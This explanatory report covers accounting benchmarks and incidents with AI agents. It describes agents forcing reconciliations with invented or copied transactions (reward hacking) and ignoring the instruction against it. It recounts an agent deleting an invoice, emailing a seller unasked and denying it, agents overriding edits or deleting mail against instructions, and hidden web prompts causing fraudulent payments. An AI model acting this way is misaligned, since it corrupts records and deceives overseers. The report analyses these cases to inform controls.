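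The 391 restatements are the errors left after reviewers, reconciliations and auditors have removed most of the mistakes. They reflect a whole system of people and ordinary software with its checks in place, so they shouldn't be used as a human error rate to hold AI agents to. An agent posting entries unsupervised should be compared with a clerk's first draft, which will contain far more errors. The count also leaves out errors that nobody has found. Hub Group's 2023 accounts, for example, would have counted as correct until May 2026.

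Neither SunPower nor Hub Group attributed its errors to an AI agent in these announcements, and the statistics don't show whether any other company has had to restate because of one. Ideagen's headline figures group restatements by accounting issue, so a restatement caused by an agent booking revenue too early would be counted under revenue recognition, just as if a clerk had made the error. Company filings can be equally vague about the cause. In its April notice, SunPower blamed weaknesses in "control activities, information and communication, and monitoring activities", which would fit a careless clerk, a faulty program or an AI agent equally well. Investors learned about Albatross from a press release issued the same day.

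Errors also take time to reach these counts. SunPower's first faulty report stood for 11 months, and Hub Group's 2023 accounts stood for more than two years. If AI agents' mistakes take as long to surface, many posted in 2026 will not appear as restatements until 2027 or 2028.

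## AccountingBench: AI agents keep a company's books for a year

In July 2025 Penrose, a New York company working on AI for accounting, published AccountingBench. It was the first widely noticed test of whether errors build up when AI agents keep a company's books. An agent closed a real company's books month after month, starting each close from the balances it had left the month before. Most AI tests ask separate questions, so one wrong answer does not affect the next.

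### A real company's records

The company sells software by subscription and has millions of dollars in revenue. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), Penrose took one year of the company's financial data and compared each agent's balances with those of a certified public accountant (CPA). The models dated from mid-2025 or earlier and included Claude, Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3. Their developers have since replaced all of them.

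The team explained the set-up on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, in a discussion that frontpage reproduces. They loaded the ledger with the company's list of accounts and eight months of earlier transactions, so the agent could look up how the company had treated similar purchases. The agent could query the records, run Python programs and write new tools for itself. The team cleared the model's working text at the start of each month, but the agent could still look up its past decisions and comments. The agent had to reconcile the ledger with bank statements and other outside records by identifying the transactions that made up any difference.

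After the first close, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the CPA's. Later the gap grew to more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. A new 1% error every month, always in the same direction, would have added up to only 12% after a year, so the agents must have done worse in later months than in the first. Weaker models did not get that far. *AI In Accounting*, Lee's summary for an accounting firm's clients, reports that some could not close even one month.

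Differences of judgment may account for part of the 1% gap, but a 15% gap is too large to explain that way. Penrose ran each model three times and charted the run with the best final accuracy, so the typical result was probably worse than the published one. A company using such an agent could not pick the best run, because it would have no CPA's books to compare the runs with.

### How errors carry forward

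A member of the Penrose team said the first month went well because the agents could copy the treatment of similar past transactions and because the opening balances were clean, which made any discrepancy easy to trace. Neither advantage lasted. In one later month, an agent found that a bank account's opening balance in the ledger differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000. Agents tended to respond to such gaps by doing nothing or by making one quick pass without removing duplicates. The balances stayed wrong, which made the next month even harder.

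Many of the original mistakes were ordinary. For example, Claude recorded a web hosting bill as a software subscription, although hosting is a direct cost of running the company's product. This error overstates gross profit but leaves net profit unchanged. One forum user objected that no outsider could know what the supplier did. The team replied that the eight months of history included earlier hosting bills, and that the agents often, but not always, followed such examples.

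Agents also posted entries before they understood the source data, and then struggled to correct them. According to Lee, they had trouble with costs and revenue that belong to a different month from the payment, and tended to record everything when cash moved instead. If a customer pays $12,000 in January for a year's subscription, the company should record $1,000 of revenue a month. An agent that records all $12,000 at once makes January's revenue $11,000 too high and each of the next 11 months' revenue $1,000 too low.

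An invented example shows how one such mistake can spread. A small company starts the year with $50,000 in the bank. In January it finishes a job and invoices the customer for $6,000. Its AI agent correctly records the revenue but debits Cash instead of Accounts Receivable, as if the customer had already paid. At the end of the month, the ledger shows $6,000 more cash than the bank does. The agent attributes the difference to a deposit that hasn't reached the bank yet, which is a normal reason for one, and the January check passes.

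The customer pays in February. The agent finds no unpaid invoice in the ledger, so it records the $6,000 as a new sale. The ledger still shows $6,000 more than the bank account, but now no deposit is pending. The agent searches the history, finds a $6,000 payment to a contractor from the previous autumn and posts it again as a February expense, which makes the balances agree.

In March the agent sees the contractor's fee in February's books and no bill for March. It assumes the bill is late and records another $6,000 expense and an equal debt to the contractor.

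| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening cash in the ledger | $50,000 | $61,000 | $66,000 |
| Receipts posted | $26,000 | $26,000 | $20,000 |
| Payments posted | $15,000 | $21,000 | $15,000 |
| Closing cash in the ledger | $61,000 | $66,000 | $71,000 |
| Closing cash at the bank | $55,000 | $66,000 | $71,000 |
| Result of the check | passes, with a $6,000 deposit "on its way" | passes | passes |
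| Error in revenue | none | $6,000 too high | none |
| Error in expenses | none | $6,000 too high | $6,000 too high |
| Error in profit | none | none | $6,000 too low |

By the end of March, recording one invoice to the wrong account had led to a false sale, two false expenses and a debt owed to nobody. The bank reconciliation passed every month. In March the ledger and the bank agreed exactly, even though that was the only month when profit was wrong.

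### Forcing the totals to agree

The contractor payment in this example is modelled on what Penrose saw. The forum discussion quotes Penrose's results page as saying that agents got past the checks by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones". One agent that had trouble with plus and minus signs wrote in its log, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference".

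Penrose had told the agents not to do this. A team member said the instruction made the behavior less frequent at first, but the models eventually ignored it. Such an instruction is about as strong as Citigroup's soft warnings. The team thought these errors looked more like reward hacking, where a model meets the measure of success without doing the task, than hallucination, where it makes up facts.

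It would have been better for the February check to fail, because a person would then have seen which account was wrong and by how much. They could have searched the ledger for $6,000, found two receipts from the same customer and reversed one in a few minutes. The false payment hid the discrepancy and left the double sale in place. It also gave the agent a precedent to copy in March. Anyone who later reviews February will see a real supplier, a familiar amount and a reconciliation that passed, so they have little reason to look further.

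People also create entries to make the books reconcile. Penrose wrote that a human accountant would never behave in these ways, but one forum user replied that bookkeepers create such entries very often, and another gave their usual name, plug entries. A plug in an account called "unexplained differences" is easy to find, but an entry that an agent makes by copying a genuine supplier's payment is much harder to spot.

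Asking for a set of transactions that adds up to the difference is also a weak check, because such a set nearly always exists. Forty transactions can be combined in about a trillion ways. If they add up to $1 million, there are only 100 million possible totals to the cent, so each total has about 11,000 combinations on average. An agent that can write Python can search for a combination that matches the difference.

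Matching each line is a much stronger check. If the accounting system had refused to post any bank payment without a matching line on the bank statement, February's false entry would have failed, because the bank paid no contractor that month. A fixed rule can do this without AI. The rule would not have stopped the March entry, which moved no cash, so somebody would still have to ask for the contractor's bill. The agent also needs a permitted way to stop, such as leaving the $6,000 open and passing it to a person, because otherwise it can finish the month only by finding the error or hiding it.

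### How far the result applies to newer models

AccountingBench covered only one company, and Penrose had a commercial interest in the subject, since firms that build accounting AI benefit when general-purpose models do badly. Digits, which sells AI bookkeeping, reported a similar result. According to Public Accountant, Digits tested 19 general models on 17,792 transactions from more than 100 small businesses. None classified more than 70% correctly, and Digits' own system did better. Still, the Penrose team published details that a sales pitch would probably have left out, including that they expected a more rigid set-up around the same models to improve the results.

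AccountingBench deliberately used a loose set-up to see what the models could do, so each agent both posted the entries and satisfied the check on them, which segregation of duties exists to prevent. The 15% gap therefore reflects agents working almost without controls, and a company with a competent reviewer should do better.

Newer models are also much more accurate. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) found that o3 had only just passed the average junior accountant on well-defined tasks, while the latest models beat all 12 accountants in the study. But the tasks were separate, so the results don't show how a newer agent would handle a wrong opening balance it had created a month earlier. An agent that made fewer mistakes each month would carry fewer forward, but a single one could still grow as the $6,000 invoice did.

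Moriarity (2026), in *Claude is my accountant now*, set out to try an experiment similar to Penrose's with a newer Claude model. The experiment is a weak test of whether errors accumulate, because the business had revenue of only about $20,000 a year and Moriarity does not consider its books hard to keep.

### EnterpriseArena: agents that seldom close the books

In AccountingBench, the agents had to close the books every month. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, March 2026) describes EnterpriseArena, a simulation that leaves that choice to the agent. The agent acts as finance chief of a consumer lending company for 132 months. The company starts with $15 million in cash, and the run ends early if cash falls below zero. Each month the agent can make up to 20 enquiries, such as checking the cash balance or the state of the markets. It then takes one action: close the books,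 ask for new money or do nothing.

Only 16% of the runs lasted all 11 years, while two experienced finance professionals both lasted the full period. The professionals closed the books in 94.3% of months, and the eleven models averaged 12.5%. The paper's average of 19.3% includes the professionals.

| | Months in which it closed the books | Runs that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94.3% | 100% |
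| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.1% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 20% |
| Mistral Small | 20.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.0% | 20% |

GPT-5.4 explored the company's situation at the start, then did nothing in 99.1% of months and ran out of cash after about three and a half years on average. Qwen3.5-397B produced many forecasts but never closed the books to check them, and it put off raising money until the cash was nearly gone. Both agents relied on an early picture of the company that they did not update. As in AccountingBench, the model's working text was cleared every month, so an agent had only its notes and whatever it looked up.

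Closing the books is much easier in EnterpriseArena than in real life. When an agent chooses to close, the simulator produces correct statements, so the test measures whether agents look at the accounts, not whether they can prepare them. The only drawback is that the agent can't raise money that month. This doesn't explain why agents closed so rarely, because they mostly did nothing in the months when they could have closed the books.

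Closing the books more often did not reliably save the company either. Mistral Small closed them twice as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro but never survived, while Gemini survived in half its runs. Most failures came when the economy worsened between months 40 and 60, and the agents that failed had usually not raised enough money beforehand. The human experts had raised plenty in the first 20 months.

The two human players may have had an advantage. They are described as having more than eight and more than 14 years of experience, the same as the two experts who had checked the simulator for financial consistency. If these were the same two people, they already knew something about how the simulated company behaved. Two players are also too few to show how finance chiefs in general would do.

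The low survival rate does not seem to depend on which models were originally tested. A later version of *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* covers 23 models and four agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools), and 15.4% of runs survive. The low rate of closing the books is easier to fix, because a company can schedule ordinary software to start the close each month instead of leaving the decision to the agent.

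## APEX-Accounting: how often current agents err, and how

In July 2026, Mercor and Ramp published a much larger test than AccountingBench. Mercor sells expert-written tasks for AI models, and Ramp has built an AI platform for accountants. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) ran nine recent models eight times on each of 160 bookkeeping tasks in 10 simulated companies. The best model met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average, but no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right in all eight runs.

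### Ten simulated companies

Forty-two accounting experts with a median of 11 years' experience designed the companies, then wrote and solved the tasks. Each company's books stop at one month-end, so unlike AccountingBench, the test can't show errors growing from month to month. The agent gets a short request, such as to reconcile an account, that gives no method and usually no file names. It has to find the evidence itself in spreadsheets, PDFs and accounting records, some of which were made to contradict each other. A typical task needs seven or eight files.

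APEX-Accounting includes 61 reconciliations, 45 tasks on schedules and accruals (closing adjustments not triggered by an invoice), 28 comparisons of results with budgets or earlier periods, and 26 data-entry tasks. Schedules and accruals were the hardest for nearly every model. Claude Fable 5, the overall leader, met 51% of the criteria on those tasks and 59% on reconciliations.

Each task has about 14 yes-or-no criteria, for example whether the answer states a particular amount. An AI model that was not among the nine grades the answers, and it agreed with human experts on 97.1% of 1,687 criteria. A faulty answer key could also produce low scores, so experts who had never seen the tasks solved 20 of them from scratch. They disagreed with the official answers on three of 276 criteria, all in one task.

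### Partial credit and full solutions

The main score is the average share of criteria an agent meets across three of its eight runs. The stricter measures count a task as solved only if the agent meets every criterion. The share of tasks solved at least once in eight runs shows an agent's best case, and the share solved in all eight shows its reliability.

| | Criteria met | Tasks solved in one run, on average | Solved at least once in eight | Solved in all eight |
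|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.7% | 4.0% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 40.8% | 4.1% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 37.0% | 2.9% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.4% | 2.6% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 24.4% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 0% |

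The first two columns differ partly because completing a task requires meeting every criterion. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 14 criteria would complete the task only 49% of the time. On 93 of the 160 tasks, no model produced a full solution in any run.

The successes were concentrated in a few tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved 20.1% of the tasks, or about 32, at least once in eight runs, and on those it succeeded in slightly under half of its runs. If it had had the same 9.5% chance on every task, it would have solved about 55% of them at least once. A company that got the right answer on one of these tasks could easily get a wrong one at the next close.

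Running the agent twice and comparing the answers would expose some of these errors, but not the ones it repeats. Different models sometimes made the same mistake too. In a task about a new tenant, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of the new lease as the total for the whole business. A company that used one of them to check the other might well have missed the error.

### The effect of choosing hard tasks

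These scores come from tasks chosen for their difficulty, so they don't show that agents get nearly half of ordinary bookkeeping wrong. Mercor started with 599 candidate tasks, but leading models scored too well on them to distinguish between the models. It then ran three models and kept the 16 hardest tasks from each of the companies where the models did worst. The 160 published tasks are therefore roughly the hardest quarter of what the experts wrote. If Claude Fable 5 had scored, say, 95% on the rest, its average over all 599 would have been about 85%.

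A model's score can depend heavily on which tasks are chosen. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 of its attempts at the four simplified tasks that Barton gave to junior accountants. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports that it scored 54.5% on the full benchmark. The accountants averaged about 37% on the simplified tasks, so there is no reason to think they would have beaten the models on the full ones. Barton attributes their low scores partly to the design of the tasks, which had evolved to trip up AI models, and in which one overlooked number could make most of an answer wrong.

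Mercor also removed 24 tasks in which the agent should have refused or asked for missing information, because there were few of them and they would have needed a person to reply. The scores therefore don't measure whether an agent knows when to stop and ask, though asking is a large part of a bookkeeper's job.

Newer models score higher on Mercor's list, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 61.8% and GPT-6 Astra at 57.9%. Claude Fable 5 is still at the paper's 56.4%. Mercor has also revised the benchmark, and the highest score on the new version is 71.5%, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*.

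That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The revised test has 100 tasks instead of 160 and averages four runs instead of three. Its grader penalizes an agent for hedging across several answers, which should lower scores. The paper gave persistent failures a zero when the model was at fault, but Mercor now reruns persistent failures up to three times, which should raise scores.

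The choice of tasks may matter more than any of these changes. If the 100 tasks are a subset of the original 160, dropping 60 on which Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 46% would raise its score from 61.8% to 71.5% even if the model had not improved. Even on the revised test, the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

### Where the agents went wrong

To find out why agents fail, Benchek and colleagues had an AI model classify 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models. It assigned each run one of 39 kinds of failure, grouped into seven categories, from a taxonomy that accounting experts helped draw up.

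| Failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| **Reasoning** | **53** |
| Wrong conclusion from text or other non-numeric evidence | 22 |
| Wrong way of filtering, combining or adding up data | 16 |
| Correct result found, then dropped or contradicted | 7 |
| If-then rule ignored or misapplied | 5 |
| Sources not properly combined | 3 |
| **Finding information** | **10** |
| **Following instructions** | **8** |
| **Planning and self-correction** | **3** |
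| **Using tools** | **0** |

None of the 74 runs was classified as a failure of tool use or calculation, though the taxonomy has a type for each. The agents usually opened the right files and did the sums correctly, but then used the wrong figure or misjudged what a document allowed. In one run, Muse Spark 1.1 split an amount correctly and then rescaled the shares, which made them wrong.

The sample is small and includes only runs that went badly, so errors in better runs may have other causes. Still, these failures are hard for the usual automatic checks to catch. Software can easily reject an entry whose debits and credits differ, but not one based on the wrong document.

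In one example, Claude Fable 5 released a $15,000 donation that an organization was holding under a donor's restriction. Releasing it required the donor's written authorization, but the agent found a program director's report and treated it as the authorization.

Nonprofits report restricted gifts separately from money they can spend freely. Releasing a gift moves it from the first category to the second without changing total assets or the bank balance, so the entry balances and the bank reconciliation passes. But the organization now appears to have $15,000 more to spend as it likes, and may spend it in a way the donor ruled out. Requiring the agent to attach an authorization might not have helped, because the agent could have attached the director's report, and someone would still have had to read it and check who had signed it.

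The second case comes from Mercor's public sample, outside the 160 scored tasks. A small law firm sometimes pays outside costs for clients. It should record the recoverable costs as an asset, called client cost advances, until it gets the money back. Instead, it had posted $23,500 of contract attorney fees for one client's case as an expense. The task was to reconcile the firm's list of advances with the general ledger and find any costs in the wrong place.

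Muse Spark 1.1 made 41 tool calls. It found that the list and the ledger account were both zero and concluded that they reconciled. It checked three other balances, which also agreed, and spotted $2,950 of mislabeled costs in a worksheet. It then reported that the ledger needed no correction.

Neither zero balance included the attorney fees, so their match did not show that the fees were in the right place. The firm's expenses were $23,500 too high and its profit was too low by the same amount, the opposite of what happened with the distributor's freight bills. The agent had retrieved the attorneys' bills but never opened the addendum that allowed the firm to recover the fees. Benchek and colleagues therefore classify the run mainly as an incomplete search, followed by a reasoning error. A reviewer who read only the agent's final message would have seen a list of passed checks.

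### Better software and bigger budgets

Benchek and colleagues also tested a more rigid set-up, of the kind the Penrose team had expected to help, using software modelled on Ramp's own. The software blocked identical repeated tool calls, checked the inputs to each tool and let the agent hand parts of the job to helper agents. It raised scores by only 1.2 percentage points on average, and only Grok 4.5 had a statistically reliable gain. The failure analysis would predict this result, since the software mostly guards against tool errors and these agents' tool use was already sound.

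Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026) note in *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* that the experiment left out the controls, memory and accounting skills in Ramp's actual product. It also didn't test fixed rules on the books themselves, such as matching each payment to the bank statement. The result therefore doesn't mean that accounting controls are useless.

A larger budget helped some models a lot. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria with a budget of $1 per task and 55.2% with a budget of $50, of which it spent about $32 on average. Muse Spark 1.1 gained less than five percentage points over the same range and spent about $5 per task with the $50 budget. A company that caps an expensive model's spending too tightly may therefore get more errors.

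Within a given budget, agents tended to score lower on the tasks where they spent more, presumably because those tasks were harder. With a $10 cap, each extra dollar Claude Fable 5 spent on a task was associated with a score about six points lower. Unusually high spending could therefore be an easy way to decide which entries a person reviews first. But the relationship nearly disappeared at the $50 cap, so a company would have to test this on its own agent before relying on it.

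### Short tasks with high scores

Models score much higher on other tests. *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark*, from DualEntry, gave models 101 short tasks in an October 2026 round. Gemini 4 Argon tied for first place with 91.1% of tasks passed, and it passed 86.1% of the tasks three times out of three. It took 18 seconds per task on average, whereas Claude Fable 5 took about 22 minutes per run in APEX-Accounting.

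The short tasks mostly supply the facts that an APEX agent must look for. In one, the model must reconcile a bank balance of $8,200 with a ledger balance of $9,700, given a $1,500 deposit on its way to the bank. The arithmetic is trivial once the model is told about the deposit. In the earlier example of the $6,000 invoice, the AI agent also did the arithmetic correctly, but it assumed a deposit that did not exist.

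A month-end close involves many such steps. If an agent gets each step right 91.1% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes seven steps without a mistake only 52% of the time. The two tests' headline results may therefore conflict less than they appear to.

DualEntry's pass mark is also generous. Except in multiple-choice questions, a response passes if it scores at least 0.8 out of 1, and a task passes if the model succeeds in two runs out of three. If the checks covered five equally weighted details of an entry, a model could get one wrong every time and still pass. DualEntry warns that a pass doesn't prove every detail correct. Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of AI agents on tax work, requires 95% of the points, and the best model tested passes only 10.8% of attempts. The tax tasks are also harder, so the pass mark explains only part of the difference in pass rates.

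The average score also doesn't show where an agent is weak. Gemini 4 Argon classified every transaction correctly but passed only 9 of the 12 bank reconciliation tasks. A company that chose it for its overall score and used it for reconciliations would be relying on one of its weaker skills.

DualEntry sells accounting software with built-in AI, so it has a commercial interest in its co-founder's argument, reported in Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*, that AI errors can spread through financial reports unless a system validates them. The best model scored 77.3% in the earlier round covered by that article. This interest doesn't obviously favor any one model, and DualEntry can't adjust individual marks because fixed rules grade the answers, but it chose the tasks and the pass mark.

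### Balance sheets that don't follow from the entries

An agent can also post reasonable entries and then report totals that don't match them. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts for invented businesses. Each model had to write the journal entries, cite the documents behind them and state the final balance sheet. The researchers then ran the model's entries through ordinary ledger software to produce a second balance sheet, and compared both with the correct one.

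| | Stated balance sheet correct | Balance sheet computed from its entries correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% |

For four of the six models, the balance sheet they stated was correct far less often than the one implied by their own entries. Gemini 3 Flash made the best entries in the group, but anyone who read only its summary would have thought it much worse than GPT-5. Grok 4.3 had a small gap partly because it submitted only 40% of the expected number of entries.

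A company can easily prevent this error by taking its totals from the ledger software, which adds up accounts reliably, and never from the agent's message. The six models are also older or smaller than the current leaders and ran with little or no extended reasoning, so newer agents probably do better.

Wrong citations are harder to deal with. In a smaller set of records, 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the right accounts and amounts cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions to cite carefully lowered that rate by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4. Saved documents speed up a restatement only if they are the right ones. Wrong ones could make it take longer than having none, because an auditor would first have to discover that they are unreliable.

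Tumpati and colleagues also told each model where its stated totals differed from its entries and gave it one chance to revise. In three models, this raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points. But some bundles contained a deliberate contradiction, such as an expired tax exemption that a company was still using. The right response was to report the contradiction and produce no balance sheet. After the feedback, the rate at which Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified these contradictions fell by 52 points. The rate fell by 17 points for Qwen and 13 for Gemini, though Gemini's drop could be due to chance.

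As in AccountingBench, an agent that knows only that two totals differ has an incentive to make them match. A company can reduce that incentive by checking the source documents for contradictions before asking the agent to balance anything.

### From accuracy to dollars

These scores don't measure the size of a misstatement. APEX-Accounting weights all the criteria in a task equally, so in the law firm task, reporting a zero balance counts as much as stating the missed $23,500. At least two of the 24 criteria depend on finding those fees, so an agent could miss the fees, score up to 92% and leave the whole error in the accounts.

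An AI agent's accuracy can be a poor guide to how much damage its errors do. Suppose three agents each post 2,000 entries in a month for the hypothetical distributor, whose true profit is $4 million.

| Accuracy | Errors | Effect on profit, before depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 purchases of $100 each, posted to the wrong expense account | none |
| 95% | 100 repairs of $6,000 each, posted as equipment | $600,000 too high |
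| 99.95% | one repair of $600,000, posted as equipment | $600,000 too high |

The most accurate agent does as much damage as an agent that makes errors a hundred times as often. A sign-off threshold of $10,000 per entry would catch only the $600,000 repair.

Accuracy affects only the number of errors per hour in the exposure formula, and a test made of hard tasks will overstate that number for routine work. To estimate the money at risk, a company also needs the amount of each error, its direction and how long it would go unnoticed. It can get the first two by running the agent on a past month whose books an accountant has already checked and recording every difference in dollars. The malha experiment also assigns a monetary amount to each mistake.

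## Arthur, TARS and Lobstar Wilde: agents acting on records and money

Tests such as APEX-Accounting measure how often agents make mistakes, but the damage also depends on what an agent can do after making one. Three people have described mistakes by agents they ran. One agent deleted an invoice, another prepared refunds nobody had asked for, and a third gave away cryptocurrency with a paper value of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

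These three cases are anecdotes and give no error rate. For Accounting Today's *Rogue agents*, which covers Arthur and TARS, reporters asked AI specialists in accounting about times when an agent had done something they didn't want, so the article leaves out jobs that went well, and nobody counted those.

### Two suspected duplicates

Aaron Harris, chief technology officer of the accounting software company Sage, built an agent called Arthur to see whether good reasoning could replace the structure that accounting software provides. He gave it a plain spreadsheet to maintain. Arthur found two invoices from the same supplier for the same amount on the same day, concluded they were duplicates, and deleted one without asking.

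The sources disagree about whose invoices these were. Accounting Today describes the books of a fictional company, while Harris writes in his own article that he built Arthur to track his other agents' spending. Harris also found that Arthur had moved costs from "AI Expenses" to "Cloud Services" and had entered dates as text that the spreadsheet couldn't read.

TARS works for Ellen Choi, the head of Edgefield Group, an accounting consultancy that focuses on AI. She asked it to watch sales of the company's AI courses and report anything notable. One firm had bought courses in an unusual pattern, and TARS mistook the purchases for duplicate payments. It recommended thousands of dollars in refunds and prepared them for approval. TARS had read-only access, so no money moved, and Choi did not approve the refunds.

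The two agents made much the same inference. Matching names, amounts and dates are a sensible reason to suspect a duplicate, but a customer can also buy the same thing twice in one day. Checking invoice numbers or order records, or asking the other party, would usually show which had happened. Neither account mentions the agent doing any of this before it chose a remedy.

Permissions explain the different outcomes better than accuracy does. TARS was wrong but did no harm. Arthur deleted an invoice before anyone could check whether it was a duplicate. Harris does not say whether it was, so Arthur may have been right. If a real company's agent deleted a genuine $2,000 invoice and its ledger entry, the company's expenses and debts to suppliers would each be $2,000 too low, and it might not notice until the supplier asked for payment.

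Arthur should have been able to mark an invoice as suspicious but not delete it. Read-only access protected Choi only because she checked what TARS had prepared. She says the refunds would have gone out if she had approved them without looking.

Arthur also had access to Harris's inbox. It saw a shipping notice, assumed that Harris would not be home for the delivery and emailed the seller to reschedule. When Harris asked about the email, Arthur denied sending it and told him to prove that it had. Harris then retired the agent. A company can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did, so it needs a log that the agent can't change. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the software around the agent keeps its audit logs outside the memory that the agent reads and writes.

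### Lobstar Wilde's 52 million tokens

In February 2026 Nik Pash, who works at OpenAI, gave an agent named Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet holding $50,000, a social media account and permission to trade. He describes what happened in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. Strangers created a token named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and sending them to people who begged from it online.

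It ran on OpenClaw, a software framework for AI agents. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw replaces the older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. Before compaction, it prompts the agent to save important facts to files, which every new session loads. This time the conversation crashed first, because it contained a tool name longer than 200 characters and the model provider rejected every further request.

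Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. The agent picked up its habit of giving tokens away from them, but did not learn that it already owned 52 million tokens, a fact it had never saved to a file.

A stranger then asked the agent for 4 SOL (about $320 in the Solana network's currency) to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 of tokens and checked its balance. It saw 52 million tokens, assumed it had just bought them all, and sent them to the stranger.

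In bookkeeping terms, the agent mistook the closing balance for the day's purchase. It could have avoided the error by checking the balance before and after the purchase, then sending only the difference. Even a rough check would have helped, because at Pash's valuation the wallet held about 1,500 times as many tokens as $300 could buy.

The $250,000 figure probably comes from the agent's own post (reproduced by ForkLog), which puts the gift at "a quarter million dollars". The post is a poor source, since it also says the agent had meant to send four dollars. Pash estimates about $450,000, and SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* gives $441,000 at the time of the transfer. But the stranger sold the tokens within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, presumably because there weren't enough buyers at the quoted price. Pash could not have sold them quickly for $450,000 either.

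SolanaFloor also reports speculation that the gift was a publicity stunt. The publicity brought in trading fees, which helped lift the wallet to more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend. The transfer is recorded on a public blockchain, but the explanation of its cause comes only from Pash. His account is fairly believable because it is detailed and does not flatter him.

Pash could have kept most of the tokens in a second wallet that the agent couldn't access. A hard limit on the size of each transfer would also have stopped the payment. A list of approved recipients would not have suited this agent, because its gifts always went to strangers. Pash did tell the agent to make no mistakes, according to SolanaFloor.

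### Instructions that don't last

Agents can lose instructions the same way they lose facts. Another OpenClaw user, Summer Yue, asked her agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. According to her explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left the instruction out. The agent kept deleting mail while she messaged it to stop.

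A company could easily repeat this mistake by testing an accounting agent on a few dozen invoices. The agent might follow every rule in the test, then stop following one partway through a real month-end close only because the close involves more text.

Saving the instruction permanently may not be enough. Kacee Johnson, who co-founded the AI Native Accounting Foundation, told Accounting Today that Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, repeatedly overwrote her edits to files with its own earlier versions. She saved a rule in its settings telling it to ask before changing a source file, but it generally followed the rule only for that session. She now saves her version under another name or in another place, or has the agent make suggestions in the chat, and either method works even if the agent forgets the rule.

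Other specialists rely more on instructions. Byron Patrick of Karbon, which makes software for accounting firms, asked an assistant to help organize his thoughts after a customer conversation, but it also created a shared document and drafted a message to his team. He blames the agent's tendency to fill gaps in its instructions with guesses, and he now requires it to present a plan before it acts. That should expose a wrong assumption early, if the agent follows this instruction and someone reads the plan.

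Choi had TARS derive a general rule from its near-miss. TARS must compare independent sources before recommending anything consequential and, by default, send a confirmation email instead of acting. The rule addresses the error, but Choi still withholds write access. Arthur's message to the seller shows that sending an email can also be an unwanted action.

Extra rules can also make an agent worse at some tasks. Jason Bradley of Caseware, an audit software company, tested an agent with and without accounting instructions he had written. The instructions raised its score on basic classification from 71% to 100%, but lowered its score on defining concepts from 86% to 76%. A company that adds a rule after every mistake should therefore retest the tasks the agent already did well.

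### Only the access the task needs

In security, least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task requires. This limits the damage from a wrong assumption, even one nobody foresaw.

| Agent | Access its task required | Further access it had |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur | Read invoices and add rows | Delete and change rows, send email |
| TARS | Read course sales | None that could move money |
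| Lobstar Wilde | Send a few hundred dollars of tokens at a time | Send everything in the wallet |

Read access can also be too broad. Avani Desai, who runs the accounting firm Schellman, told Accounting Today that in one test an agent pulled irrelevant material into its work because it could see more information than it needed. Her team narrowed the access, made the instructions more specific and added human review where the output could have real effects. Hidden text in web pages has also led agents to make fraudulent payments, according to the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*.

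The drawback is that people have to carry out or approve the work the agent can't finish. Harris cites research by Sage and the market research firm IDC in which finance leaders spent more than 15 hours a week checking AI output. Sage sells software meant to make AI output easier to trust, so it has an interest in that number, but checking does take time. A company can reduce this work by letting an agent do things that are easy to undo, such as labeling an invoice or drafting an entry, and holding back deletions and payments. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites research in which holding outside actions for a check before they ran reduced irreversible mistakes. TARS's staged refunds went through much the same process, with Choi checking them.

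### Who pays when an agent loses money

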